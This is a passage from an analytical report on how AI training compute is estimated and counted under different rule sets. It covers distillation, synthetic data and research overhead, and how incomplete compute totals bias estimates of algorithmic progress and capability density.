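| Attention omitted, DeepSeek-V3 | 12% | no | yes |
| Full recomputation included | 25% | no | yes |
| Sparse peak used for ordinary training | 50% | no | no |
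| 40% utilisation assumed for Beam | 68% | no | no |
| Multiply-and-add counted as one operation | 100% | no | no |

The 30% margin is therefore wide enough to cover the 6ND rule's error in ordinary cases, but not errors from using the wrong peak speed or a bad guess at utilisation. The margin also matters near a threshold, because a developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and still be within the margin.

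The Forum describes the hardware method as chip-days multiplied by peak speed, with no allowance for utilisation. This gives an upper bound on training compute, which is eight times too high as an estimate for Beam. The bound is still useful for the initial screening the Forum has in mind, because a run whose upper bound is below a threshold needs no further calculation.

### Model H

One model in the Commission's annex shows the two methods disagreeing by a factor of ten. "Model H" is a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. The annex uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and assumes 50% utilisation:

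370,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The annex gives the result as 6.5 × 10²³, the highest of its eight models. The description matches Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, whose model card lists 370,000 hours on the same type of chip. The card also gives 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion pre-training tokens, so the 6ND rule yields

6 × (1.23 × 10⁹) × (9 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.6 × 10²² FLOP

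This figure is a tenth of the annex's and below the 10²³ threshold for general-purpose models. Using it would also move Model H from the highest of the eight models to the lowest. The parameter count does not explain the difference, because this model ties its input and output embedding tables.

Attention explains only a small part of the gap. It takes a relatively large share of the compute in this model because the model's vectors are only 2,048 numbers wide. But if Meta used passages of about 8,000 tokens, as it did for most of Llama 3.1 405B's training, counting the full grid would raise the total by about half, to roughly 10²³ FLOP, which is still less than a sixth of the annex's figure.

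If the chips did nothing but train this model, their utilisation was about 5%, far below the usual range. But they may also have run two larger teachers, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, since Meta trained the model partly on their outputs, according to its model card. Running both teachers over all 9 trillion tokens would take about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the chips could have delivered in 370,000 hours even at full 16-bit speed. Running the 8B teacher alone would take 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP, which would raise utilisation to a more believable 16%. But the card lists 86,000 hours separately for generating the teachers' outputs, so at least some of this work falls outside the 370,000 hours.

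Llama 3.2 3B, the larger model on the same card, has 3.21 billion parameters and took 460,000 hours. If Meta trained both models on the same number of tokens, the 3B needed 2.6 times as much arithmetic but only 24% more time. Doing the extra arithmetic in the additional 90,000 hours implies a utilisation of 33%, which is normal. At that rate, the 1B's own arithmetic would have taken about 56,000 hours, leaving some 314,000 hours that did not depend on the model's size. These could include teacher work, time spent waiting for the teachers' outputs, or training a larger network before Meta pruned it, but two models are too few to tell which.

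The annex's figure therefore depends on a utilisation rate that the 6ND count does not support. The total could come close to 6.5 × 10²³ only if it included compute beyond the model's own training, and whether it should depends on the rules for teacher models.

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and that regulators use the geometric mean, the square root of their product, though an annex to the study recommends the harmonic mean. For Model H, the geometric mean is 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP and the harmonic mean is 1.2 × 10²³. Both are above the general-purpose line, but neither corrects the assumption that caused the disagreement. Erben and colleagues also suggest examining large gaps more closely, which is more useful here. Measured utilisation and a breakdown of the 370,000 hours would show how much of the time went into training the model itself.

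## Which activities a compute total includes

Before using either method of calculating training compute, a developer has to decide which work to count. Model H's total, for example, depends on whether the work of its teacher models counts. The developer also has to decide whether to count synthetic data, abandoned experiments, and reward models, which score answers during post-training. A total that includes all this work can be several times as large as one that covers only pre-training and post-training.

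### Four sets of rules

The Frontier Model Forum and the European Commission wrote their rules for developers who report their own figures, while Epoch AI's rules are for a database that relies largely on outside estimates. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for future standards. Developers would count all the money and compute they spend upstream of the finished system, except for existing resources that anyone can get for free and work that only reduces risks to society. They could use reasonable estimates but would have to submit itemised reports that regulators can audit. Laws would set separate thresholds for cost and compute, because a developer can save money by replacing human-written data, which takes no compute, with cheaper machine-written data that takes a lot. Regulators would update the thresholds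 and standards regularly.

The Commission defines training compute in two ways. For an ordinary general-purpose model, it means only the compute that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. To assess whether a model poses systemic risk, a developer must instead use a "cumulative" total, which generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. The table uses the cumulative definition. An activity is marked "Implied" if a rule set does not name it but one of the rule set's general principles seems to cover it.

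| Activity | Frontier Model Forum | European Commission | Casper and colleagues | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | in | in | in | in |
| Post-training | in (implied) | in | in | unclear |
| Synthetic data, kept | not stated | in | in | out |
| Synthetic data, discarded | not stated | in | in (implied) | out |
| Synthetic data, published | not stated | out | out, with an exception | out |
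| Teacher's training | not stated | out | in | out (implied) |
| Teacher's outputs | not stated | in (implied) | in (implied) | out (implied) |
| Training reward models | not stated | out | in (implied) | out (implied) |
| Discarded branches | out | out (implied) | in | not stated |
| Exploratory research | not stated | out | grey area | not stated |
| Safety work | not stated | testing out, training in (implied) | out | not stated |
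| Merged or reused weights | in if trained together | in | in, unless freely available (implied) | in for base models |

The Commission requires a developer that generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10 to count the compute for all 100, because the developer needed all of them to make the selection. If an experiment in generating synthetic data fails and the developer throws away the results, none of that compute counts.

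The Commission's rules exempt published data even when the developer published it. Casper and colleagues also exempt open data and models, because anyone can build on them and records of their origins are often inconsistent. But they suggest counting anything the developer released recently, for instance in the six months before the project began. Otherwise a company could publish a half-finished model and leave its training out of the total.

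The two rule sets differ more sharply on safety work. The Commission exempts evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. It counts the compute used to train a model to refuse criminal requests, because that training changes the model's parameters. Casper and colleagues would exempt such training to avoid discouraging it, provided the developer can show that it does not also make the model more capable. They acknowledge that this is often hard to show.

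For merged models, the Forum looks at whether a developer trained the parts together. If a company combines several separately trained models and trains the result further, all their compute counts towards one model. A chatbot and a safety filter that run side by side but aren't trained together count as two models. The Commission also counts the compute used to produce weights that a developer merely averages or uses as a starting point.

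It is unclear whether Epoch AI's compute totals include post-training, because its descriptions differ. Its guide to the database fields defines training compute as pre-training plus fine-tuning, while its guide to estimation puts fine-tuning in a separate column. An essay that Epoch AI published with writers from Google DeepMind describes the total as the sum of pre-training and post-training, excluding other uses such as generating synthetic data. Only 260 of the database's 3,731 models have a figure in the fine-tuning column, so users usually can't separate the two stages.

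### Teacher models in the Commission's draft and final text

In April 2025, the EU AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* set out draft Commission rules. The draft counted activities that formed part of a model's training or fed directly into it, such as generating synthetic data. It excluded earlier research, small test runs and the tuning of training settings, and did not mention distillation.

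Casper and colleagues, writing before the final version, understood the draft to count the compute used to train teacher models. The wording allows this reading, since a student model cannot learn from an untrained teacher. It also allows a narrower one, in which only the outputs the teacher produces for the student feed directly into the student's training.

The final guidelines exempt the compute used to train "parent model(s) used in distillation". But if the teacher writes text for a private training set, the rule on synthetic data applies, and the developer must count the compute used to generate that text. In some forms of distillation, the student instead learns from the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token. The guidelines don't mention these probabilities, but the general rule should cover the compute used to produce them, because it contributes to the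 student's capabilities. A developer with a private teacher should therefore count the compute used to run it for the student, but not the compute used to train it.

### One project, three totals

Suppose a developer trains a large private model and distils it into a smaller one for release. The table shows the compute for the smaller model in units of 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Activity | Pre- and post-training only | Commission's cumulative total | Everything |
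|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Post-training | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Private synthetic data | | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Teacher's outputs | | 1 | 1 |
| Teacher's training | | | 20 |
| Training reward models | | | 0.5 |
| Discarded branches | | | 3 |
| Recomputed activations | | | 1 |
| Total | 8 | 10.5 | 35 |

Pre-training and post-training are in every column because they directly change the model's parameters. The Commission adds the compute used to generate the synthetic data and the teacher's outputs because the model learned from them. It omits the compute used to train the teacher and the reward models, although the student benefits from what the teacher learned and the reward models' scores guide post-training. The discarded branches helped only by showing the developer what did not work. Recomputing activations saved memory but did not improve the model's abilities.

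The Commission's total is just above the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk. If the developer decided not to count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, which is less than 3% of all the compute in the project, it would report 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and fall below the threshold. Under the Commission's definition for ordinary general-purpose models, the same project comes to about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

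The broad total depends on who trained the teacher. Casper and colleagues would exempt a teacher that the developer had downloaded for free, which would reduce the total from 35 to 15. If the developer distilled the same teacher into five models and counted its training in full each time, the five totals would include 100 units for training that took 20. Counting it in full is reasonable if each total is meant to indicate what one student could have learned, but adding up the totals would overstate how much compute the developer used. None of the four rule sets includes a method for dividing a shared teacher's compute among its students.

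### DeepSeek-V4's specialist teachers

Real projects are harder to divide into separate activities. DeepSeek (2026) pre-trained V4-Pro, which has 49 billion active parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. The 6ND rule gives

6 × (49 × 10⁹) × (33 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This is 3% below the EU's systemic-risk threshold, before adding any post-training or the attention comparisons that the rule omits.

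In post-training, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models in areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, using example answers and then reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It then distilled more than ten of these specialists into one final model. That model wrote its own answers and was trained to match the probabilities the specialists gave to each token.

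DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train specialist models, then distilled them into a final model. The Commission's exemption for parent models could cover the specialists' training, although the same compute would clearly have counted as post-training if DeepSeek had applied all the reinforcement learning to one model. This is a weakness in the exemption, since the specialists' training served the same purpose as ordinary post-training. The Forum's exclusion of discarded branches also fits this case poorly. The Forum excludes them because the final model does not explicitly include information from them, but DeepSeek's final model learned directly from the specialists.

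DeepSeek also used no separate reward model for tasks whose answers are difficult to check. The same network wrote and graded answers, and DeepSeek trained both abilities together. The Commission exempts the training of reward models "whether or not the auxiliary model coincides with the concerned model", but requires developers to count any compute that directly updates the model's parameters. If a developer trained its released model in this way, both the exemption and the requirement would apply to the same compute. Counting it makes more sense, because it changes the model that people will use.

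### A distilled model with "2,000 times" less compute

Leaving out earlier training can also make a method look far more efficient than it is. Wani, Page and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models*, a study from the computer maker Lenovo, report that creating a distilled 8-billion-parameter model took over 2,000 times less compute than training its ordinary counterpart. The ordinary model is Qwen3-8B, at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The distilled model is DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which learned from a version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. The researchers estimated that R1 supplied 600 million tokens of training text and added up two costs:

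Teacher's outputs: 2 × (685 × 10⁹) × (600 × 10⁶) ≈ 8.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP

Student's training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (600 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The sum is 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. It omits Qwen's pre-training on 36 trillion tokens, which is part of the distilled model's full compute because the model is a version of Qwen3-8B that DeepSeek trained further. The sum also omits the teacher's training. According to Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, R1's pre-training run was that of DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

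The teacher's part of the sum has a smaller error, because it uses all 685 billion of R1's parameters instead of the roughly 37 billion active for each token. The next table corrects this first, then adds the missing stages one at a time.

| What the total includes | FLOP | Compared with Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Published sum | 8.5 × 10²⁰ | 2,000 times less |
| Same, with the teacher's active parameters | 7.3 × 10¹⁹ | 24,000 times less |
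| Plus the student's pre-training | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | almost equal |
| Plus the teacher's pre-training | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.9 times more |

The published ratio also depends on how long the teacher's answers were. Wani and colleagues knew there were 800,000 samples but assumed an average of 750 tokens each. Reasoning models often write much longer answers, and at an average of 7,500 tokens the ratio would fall from 2,000 to 200. The calculation also leaves out any answers that DeepSeek generated and rejected.

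Fine-tuning is a fairer comparison because it also starts from a pre-trained model. The same study estimates that fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, three times over, takes 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP. That is only 1.7 times the published figure for distillation.

Distillation can still add a lot of capability for little extra compute. In the Lenovo comparison, Llama 3.1 8B scored 10 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, while a version distilled from R1 scored 50.4. The ratio of 2,000 describes how little compute distillation takes when someone else has already trained both the student and the teacher.

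### The $6 million cost of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek's best-known cost figure, $5.576 million, covers pre-training ($5.328 million), extending the context length ($238,000) and post-training ($10,000). The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* calculates the total by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It explicitly excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment removes or changes one component of a model to measure its effect.

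The figure is plausible as the cost of the run itself. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses a general formula to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours for a model of this kind, close to the number DeepSeek reported. Its predicted cost is lower, at $2.9 million, mainly because it assumes cheaper computing.

Casper and colleagues use DeepSeek-V3 as an example of how distillation can hide compute. DeepSeek distilled reasoning skills from an R1 model into V3 during post-training but did not include the cost of training R1. Casper and colleagues argue that this made the project look far cheaper than it was.

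The criticism is right about the omission but probably overstates its size. R1 was built on V3, so adding R1's pre-training would count the same run twice. The total omits only the later training that turned V3 into R1. DeepSeek disclosed a figure for R1 in 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on the model. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that R1 cost $294,000 to train, on top of roughly $6 million for the base model. Adding the $294,000 to V3's $5.576 million gives $5.87 million, an increase of 5%. The true increase could differ, because DeepSeek describes V3's teacher only as one of the R1 series and may have used an earlier version.

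TechSpot's *In rare disclosure, DeepSeek claims R1 model training cost just $294K* describes an 80-hour run on 512 Nvidia H800 chips. That is about 41,000 chip-hours, which would cost $82,000 at the $2 rate DeepSeek used for V3. At the same rate, $294,000 would pay for 147,000 chip-hours, so if DeepSeek used that rate for R1, the figure must cover more than this run.

Even the 147,000 chip-hours DeepSeek reported are only 5.5% of the chip-hours used to pre-train V3. Epoch AI had estimated that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero, an experimental predecessor of R1, took a fifth as much compute as pre-training the base model. Either that estimate was several times too high or DeepSeek's figure leaves out some of the work.

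TechSpot contrasts the $294,000 that DeepSeek reported for training R1 with a 2023 statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that training his company's foundation models cost "much more" than $100 million. These figures are not comparable because a foundation model's cost includes pre-training, which the $294,000 excludes. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* makes this exclusion clear.

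Research is probably a much larger omission than the teacher. *DeepSeek Debates*, from the industry newsletter SemiAnalysis, points out that the $6 million also leaves out the cost of owning the hardware, and that DeepSeek spent several months of staff and chip time developing the attention design used in V3. (SemiAnalysis describes the figure as covering only pre-training, but the figure also includes the later stages.) According to The Decoder, estimates for the whole V3 project range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars. That range is too wide to show much more than that the final run was a small part of the cost.

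### How much compute falls outside the final run

Generating synthetic data can take a substantial amount of compute. Microsoft trained phi-4 on an unusually large share of synthetic data, generated by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating this data took about 25% as much compute as phi-4's pre-training, and calls the case relatively extreme. Newer uses of models in preparing data are harder to measure. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, used models to create practice environments for post-training, including tools, tasks and grading rules. Epoch AI warns that current counting rules do not handle this work neatly.

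Research and failed attempts can take more compute than the runs that a developer reports. *DeepLoop* (2026), a study of small models that reuse the same layers several times, gives an unusually complete account. Its main experiments took about 3,700 chip-hours, while variants and tests left out of the main paper took another 7,000, or 65% of the project's compute. Similarly, the final pre-training run for IBM's Granite 3 8B accounted for only a fifth of the estimated monetary cost.

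Spending gives a rough indication of how much compute the leading laboratories use for work other than training the models they release. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2024 at about $5 billion. That would pay for about 70 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental price, or 14 if computing cost five times as much. OpenAI released nowhere near that many models of that size in a year, so most of the money probably went to experiments, smaller models and training runs for models it never released.

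Published research suggests much smaller amounts. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 techniques that Meta and DeepSeek used to pre-train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and added up the compute for the experiments in the papers that introduced each one. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in total. Those for FlashAttention, a faster way to compute attention, took 6 × 10²⁰, about one five-thousandth of the compute for V3's final run. About half of the techniques needed no more compute than training GPT-2, a 2019 model.

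These numbers are lower bounds on the compute the researchers used. Barnett points out that papers usually leave out failed experiments, and that companies often test a technique again at a larger scale before relying on it. He also had no access to the unpublished techniques of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Compute per technique has grown about 2.5-fold a year among those that used more than a negligible amount, so research may take more compute today than it did in most of his examples.

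Barnett's list also shows why it is hard to assign research to one model. Of the 17 techniques he catalogued for DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek had developed only five, and many other models also use the remaining 12. Including all the research behind V3 would mean deciding how far back to go and how to divide the compute spent on each technique among the models that use it. Casper and colleagues favour broad totals but accept that basic research will remain a grey area.

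### The cost of repeating a result

A narrow total is useful for estimating how much compute it would take to repeat a result, because someone who follows a published method doesn't need to repeat the experiments that led to it. The total is also easier to check. Outsiders can compare it with the model's parameters, tokens and chips, but they have no similar way to check a developer's records of abandoned experiments. One reason the Forum gives for leaving out discarded branches is that the final model contains no explicit information from them.

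But this argument does not support counting only pre-training and post-training. To repeat the invented project, another team would also need the synthetic data, the teacher's outputs and the reward models, which would bring the total from 8 to 11 units. It could skip the discarded branches and, with enough memory, the recomputation. The total would stay at 11 if the teacher were freely available, but would rise to 31 if the teacher were private and the team had to train its own. For DeepSeek-V3, the teacher, R1, would add little to the compute needed for a repeat, because it was built on the same base model and anyone can now download it.

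A broad total is more useful for judging how hard the result was to achieve the first time. A company trying to match an unpublished method has to spend compute on its own failed attempts, so the compute used in one successful run understates what it needs. Casper and colleagues also argue for broad totals in regulation, because a developer that wants to report less compute can move work into activities that a narrow total leaves out.

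Including more activities does not necessarily make a compute total a better guide to capability, because the total gives every operation equal weight. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that it believes OpenAI built on GPT-4o. The additional reasoning training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, but the score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. Part of the gain came from letting o1-high think for longer before answering. Epoch AI expects that the same amount of extra pre-training would have barely changed the score. A failed training branch that used as much compute might add nothing.

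If developers itemised their compute, nobody would have to choose one total for every purpose. Casper and colleagues propose that developers list each activity in data preparation, pre-training, fine-tuning and testing, along with its purpose, its compute and how they calculated it. Developers would also identify any open resources they used and justify any exemption for safety work. From such a report on the invented project, a regulator could calculate the Commission's 10.5 units, while a researcher comparing training methods could use the 31 needed to repeat the result. General research would fit better in a separate company-wide figure, since most of it serves several models. Itemising would create extra work for developers and risk leaking details to competitors.

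## Effects on measured AI progress

A common measure of progress in AI training is how much less compute a newer model needs to match an older one's performance. The comparison overstates the gain if the newer model's reported compute leaves out a larger share of the work than the older model's. If both leave out the same share, the omissions cancel out.

### The bias in an efficiency gain

Suppose an old model took T_old operations in all, and a new one reached the same score with T_new. The true gain is G = T_old / T_new. A researcher who sees only a share s of each total measures

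(s_old × T_old) / (s_new × T_new) = G × (s_old / s_new)

Incomplete compute counts multiply the measured gain by s_old / s_new. Epoch AI estimates that pre-training made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted the AI Act. It also estimates that compute for reasoning training has grown about tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total. A count limited to pre-training might therefore cover 95% of an old model's compute (s_old) but only 50% of a new one's (s_new). If the old model took 10 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the new one 2.5 × 10²⁴, the true gain is 4. The counted totals are 9.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which give a gain of 7.6, or 1.9 times the true gain.

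The effect on a yearly rate depends on how long the share took to change:

| Share counted, old and new | Total gain multiplied by | Yearly rate, change over 2 years | Yearly rate, change over 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% and 95% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 95% and 50% | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 95% and 23% | 4.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 50% and 95% | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.88 |

In the invented project with a private teacher, pre-training and post-training made up 23% of all the compute (8 of 35 units). Lenovo's 2,000-fold saving from distillation is an extreme case of the bias from incomplete totals, because the calculation left out the student's pre-training. The last row shows the opposite error. If new rules made developers report fuller totals, progress would seem to slow even if nothing had changed in the laboratories.

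### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress occurs when better methods reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. The standard historical estimate is by Ho and colleagues, who in 2024 compared hundreds of language models and concluded that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They report that efficiency doubled every eight months, or grew 2.8 times a year, although a 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5 times a year.

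Their compute figures cover the run that trained each model but not post-training, which took little compute in those years. The resulting bias is small: if the training run's share of total compute fell from 99% to 90%, this would inflate the 22,000-fold gain by only a tenth. Newer models were also larger, which is a bigger problem because it makes the effects of better methods and scale hard to separate statistically. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this could lower the estimated gain about tenfold, which would make it about 2.0-fold per year.

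Gundlach and colleagues tried to reconstruct the total from individual improvements. They trained transformers with 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, reverting modern components one at a time, and compared them with LSTMs, the recurrent networks that transformers replaced. Most single components gave a gain of less than 2x. All the changes together, including the switch from LSTMs, gave 7.9x, compared with the 21.7x predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Adding published estimates for better data, tokenizers and mixture-of-experts designs raised the combined gain to 76x, still far below the 22,000x total.

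Much of the missing gain appeared when they varied the scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, but 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extending these curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a 2023 training budget, gave three factors:

352 (LSTMs to transformers) × 3.7 (dividing compute better) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The paper's own total is a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 times a year. The factor of 3.7 is the gain from dividing compute between parameters and tokens as the Chinchilla law recommends instead of as the 2020 law did. This figure holds only if developers followed each law in turn, which is uncertain. If they did, part of the measured progress came from correcting a mistake caused partly by not counting the output head.

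The total depends on a long extrapolation from very small models. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930 instead of 3,360, according to *I don't think it helps support the idea*, a forum comment that quotes that version. The revision roughly halved the total but lowered the yearly rate only from 2.23 to 2.1, because the difference is spread over eleven years.

The choice of baseline can matter even more than the extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year because it increases with scale, while their advantage over dense transformers stays at a factor of 2, which implies no progress. Measured progress is also much slower at a fixed small scale, with a gain of perhaps 20-fold over a decade at 10¹⁶ FLOP. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against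 a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) argues that this problem affects AI companies less because they probably compare new methods with their own recent ones every few months.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) separated the effect of data from that of everything else. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published model recipe and a public text collection, then trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data gave a 12-fold gain and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or a factor of 1.9 per year.

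Gundlach and colleagues credit data with a gain of at most 3. The two groups measured different things. Loss on a fixed text measures how well a model predicts that text, and carefully chosen training data may help more with answering questions than with predicting ordinary web pages. Patel and Han warn that small models benefit unusually from filtered data because they have little capacity to waste, and that better recipes may have been valuable mainly because they made very large runs possible. Their compute budget covers only the training runs, although developers of newer collections also use compute for classifiers that select the text.

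Estimates from the benchmark scores of released models tend to be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits a line in which capability rises with the logarithm of compute, at a slope k, and also rises by an amount Δb each year through better methods. Compute can then fall by a factor of e^(Δb/k) a year at the same capability. For Meta's first LLaMA family, the fitted values are 0.30 for Δb and 0.18 for k:

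e^(0.30 / 0.18) ≈ 5.3

With a slope of 0.25 instead of 0.18, the same Δb would give only 3.3. The published estimates range from 4 to 8 times a year, depending on the model family and whether the calculation follows the most capable models or those with the best methods. One 95% interval runs from 1 to 10, where 1 means no progress. The study counts the final training run and excludes distilled models, which removes one source of bias but can't correct for uncounted synthetic data.

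| Estimate | Measure of performance | Compute counted | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | loss of published models | training run of each model | 2.5 to 2.8 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | loss in small experiments, extrapolated | pre-training | 2.1 |
| Patel and Han | ten easy benchmarks, small models | pre-training | 1.9 |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | benchmark scores of released models | final run, no distilled models | 4 to 8 |

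Some estimates are far higher. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a forum post, is about how fast later developers can match a level that someone else has already reached. One commenter converted some of the post's slopes into rates of 16 to 26 times a year, and thought even this overstated catch-up progress in methods. Later developers can learn from the outputs of stronger models, so their own training totals leave out much of the compute behind the result.

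Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing the usual assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. No estimate in the table includes the experiments researchers used to discover the better methods.

### Capability per parameter

The best-known trend in model size is the "densing law", which Xiao and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2025. They define a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to perform equally well, divided by the number the model has. The highest density among open models doubled about every 3.5 months, which is almost elevenfold a year.

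A rise in density does not have to come from better methods, because a developer can also get it by training a small model for longer. The Chinchilla formula, with the constants from Pearce and Song, gives an example:

| | Model trained at Chinchilla's ratio | Small model trained for longer |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 1 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Predicted loss above the floor E | 0.25 | 0.25 |
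| Training compute (6ND) | 3.0 × 10²³ FLOP | 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP |

The small model has about six times the density of the large one, although both use the same methods and follow the same scaling law. It also took 2.4 times as much compute to train. A chart of capability per parameter would show a large gain, but one of capability per training FLOP would show a loss. The exact numbers are uncertain because 15 trillion tokens for 8 billion parameters is well outside the range that DeepMind tested. But training for this long is common. Patel and Han write that leading models now train on up to 100 times as much text as Chinchilla's ratio recommends.

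Distillation also raises density. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters. Epoch AI reports that training it took 3% of the compute used to train the teacher, so anyone starting without a teacher would need 103% to train both models.

Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, tested distillation more carefully. They had one teacher model answer the same questions twice, once briefly and once with its full reasoning. They then trained student models of five sizes, from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, on one kind of answer or the other. On open-ended mathematics, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on reasoning scored 55.4, slightly above a 14-billion-parameter student trained on brief answers. When the students are compared by parameter count, training on reasoning looks like a nearly fivefold improvement.

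However, reasoning texts are 5 to 20 times as long as brief answers, so training on them takes more compute. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on brief answers matched a 3-billion-parameter reasoning student with a fifth of the training compute. That figure must exclude pre-training, because a 7-billion-parameter model takes more than twice as much compute to pre-train as a 3-billion-parameter one on the same text. The reasoning student is therefore smaller and takes less compute in total, even though it takes more to fine-tune.

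How developers count parameters can also change the measured density of the same model. Gemma 4 E2B has 2.3 billion "effective" parameters and 5.1 billion in total, so its density is 2.2 times as high when calculated with the effective count as with the total. For a mixture-of-experts model, the choice between active and total parameters can make a far larger difference.

### Inference budgets

A chart of scores against training compute leaves out the compute a model uses when it answers. For a language model, this is roughly 2 operations × active parameters × tokens processed × attempts. A developer can increase the number of tokens and attempts without further training.

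A model that reasons for longer generates more tokens per question. OpenAI's o1-high beat GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond (77% to 48%) and on MATH Level 5, a set of difficult mathematics problems (95% to 50%). If OpenAI built o1-high on GPT-4o, as Epoch AI guesses, they would be close together on the compute axis of a chart, but o1-high would have used far more compute per question.

The effect on estimates of progress is large. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times more pre-training compute. A developer who got that benefit with 10% more training compute would appear to have improved its methods ninefold. Part of the gain is a real improvement, because GPT-4o could not have used the extra tokens nearly as well, but the rest comes from moving compute from training to use.

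Reasoning length is a poor guide to reasoning quality. In Boizard and colleagues' experiments, wrong answers came with reasoning 1.5 to 2 times as long as right ones. Developers have also learned to get the same result with less text. gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026), a summary of work by Epoch AI, reports that reaching 27% on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, took 43 million output tokens at first and 5 million eight months later. A chart that omitted inference would show no progress between the two results. Compute could have fallen by more or less than the roughly ninefold reduction in tokens, because it also depends on each model's active parameter count.

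Repeated attempts work differently. If a model solves a problem on 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, ten attempts include at least one correct answer

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

of the time, at ten times the compute. This helps only if something can pick out the correct answer, such as a program that runs the proposed code. A score that allows ten attempts is therefore not comparable with a score that allows one.

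Tools can also raise a model's score without any change in its training compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's o3 scored significantly higher with tools than without. A count of the model's tokens also excludes the compute used by the tools themselves, which may be large, for instance when they run long searches.

Pre-training loss avoids these differences because it measures how well the base model predicts text before any reasoning or tool use. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes that developers compare their models by this loss, which OpenAI reports as log-perplexity. But the loss misses real gains. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning.

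Those scores appear to be on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI finds that the highest score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the 22-point gap equals about a year and a half of frontier progress.

### Did the largest training runs stop growing?

The fivefold yearly growth in training compute began to look doubtful in 2025. That May, Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) listed as an open question whether the returns from pre-training were "really mostly dead". GPT-5 followed, and Epoch AI estimates that its final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's.

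Whether such a change counts as a slowdown depends on the total. In this invented example, a developer halves pre-training and spends much more on the later stages:

| Compute included | Earlier model | Later model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 10 | 5 | −50% |
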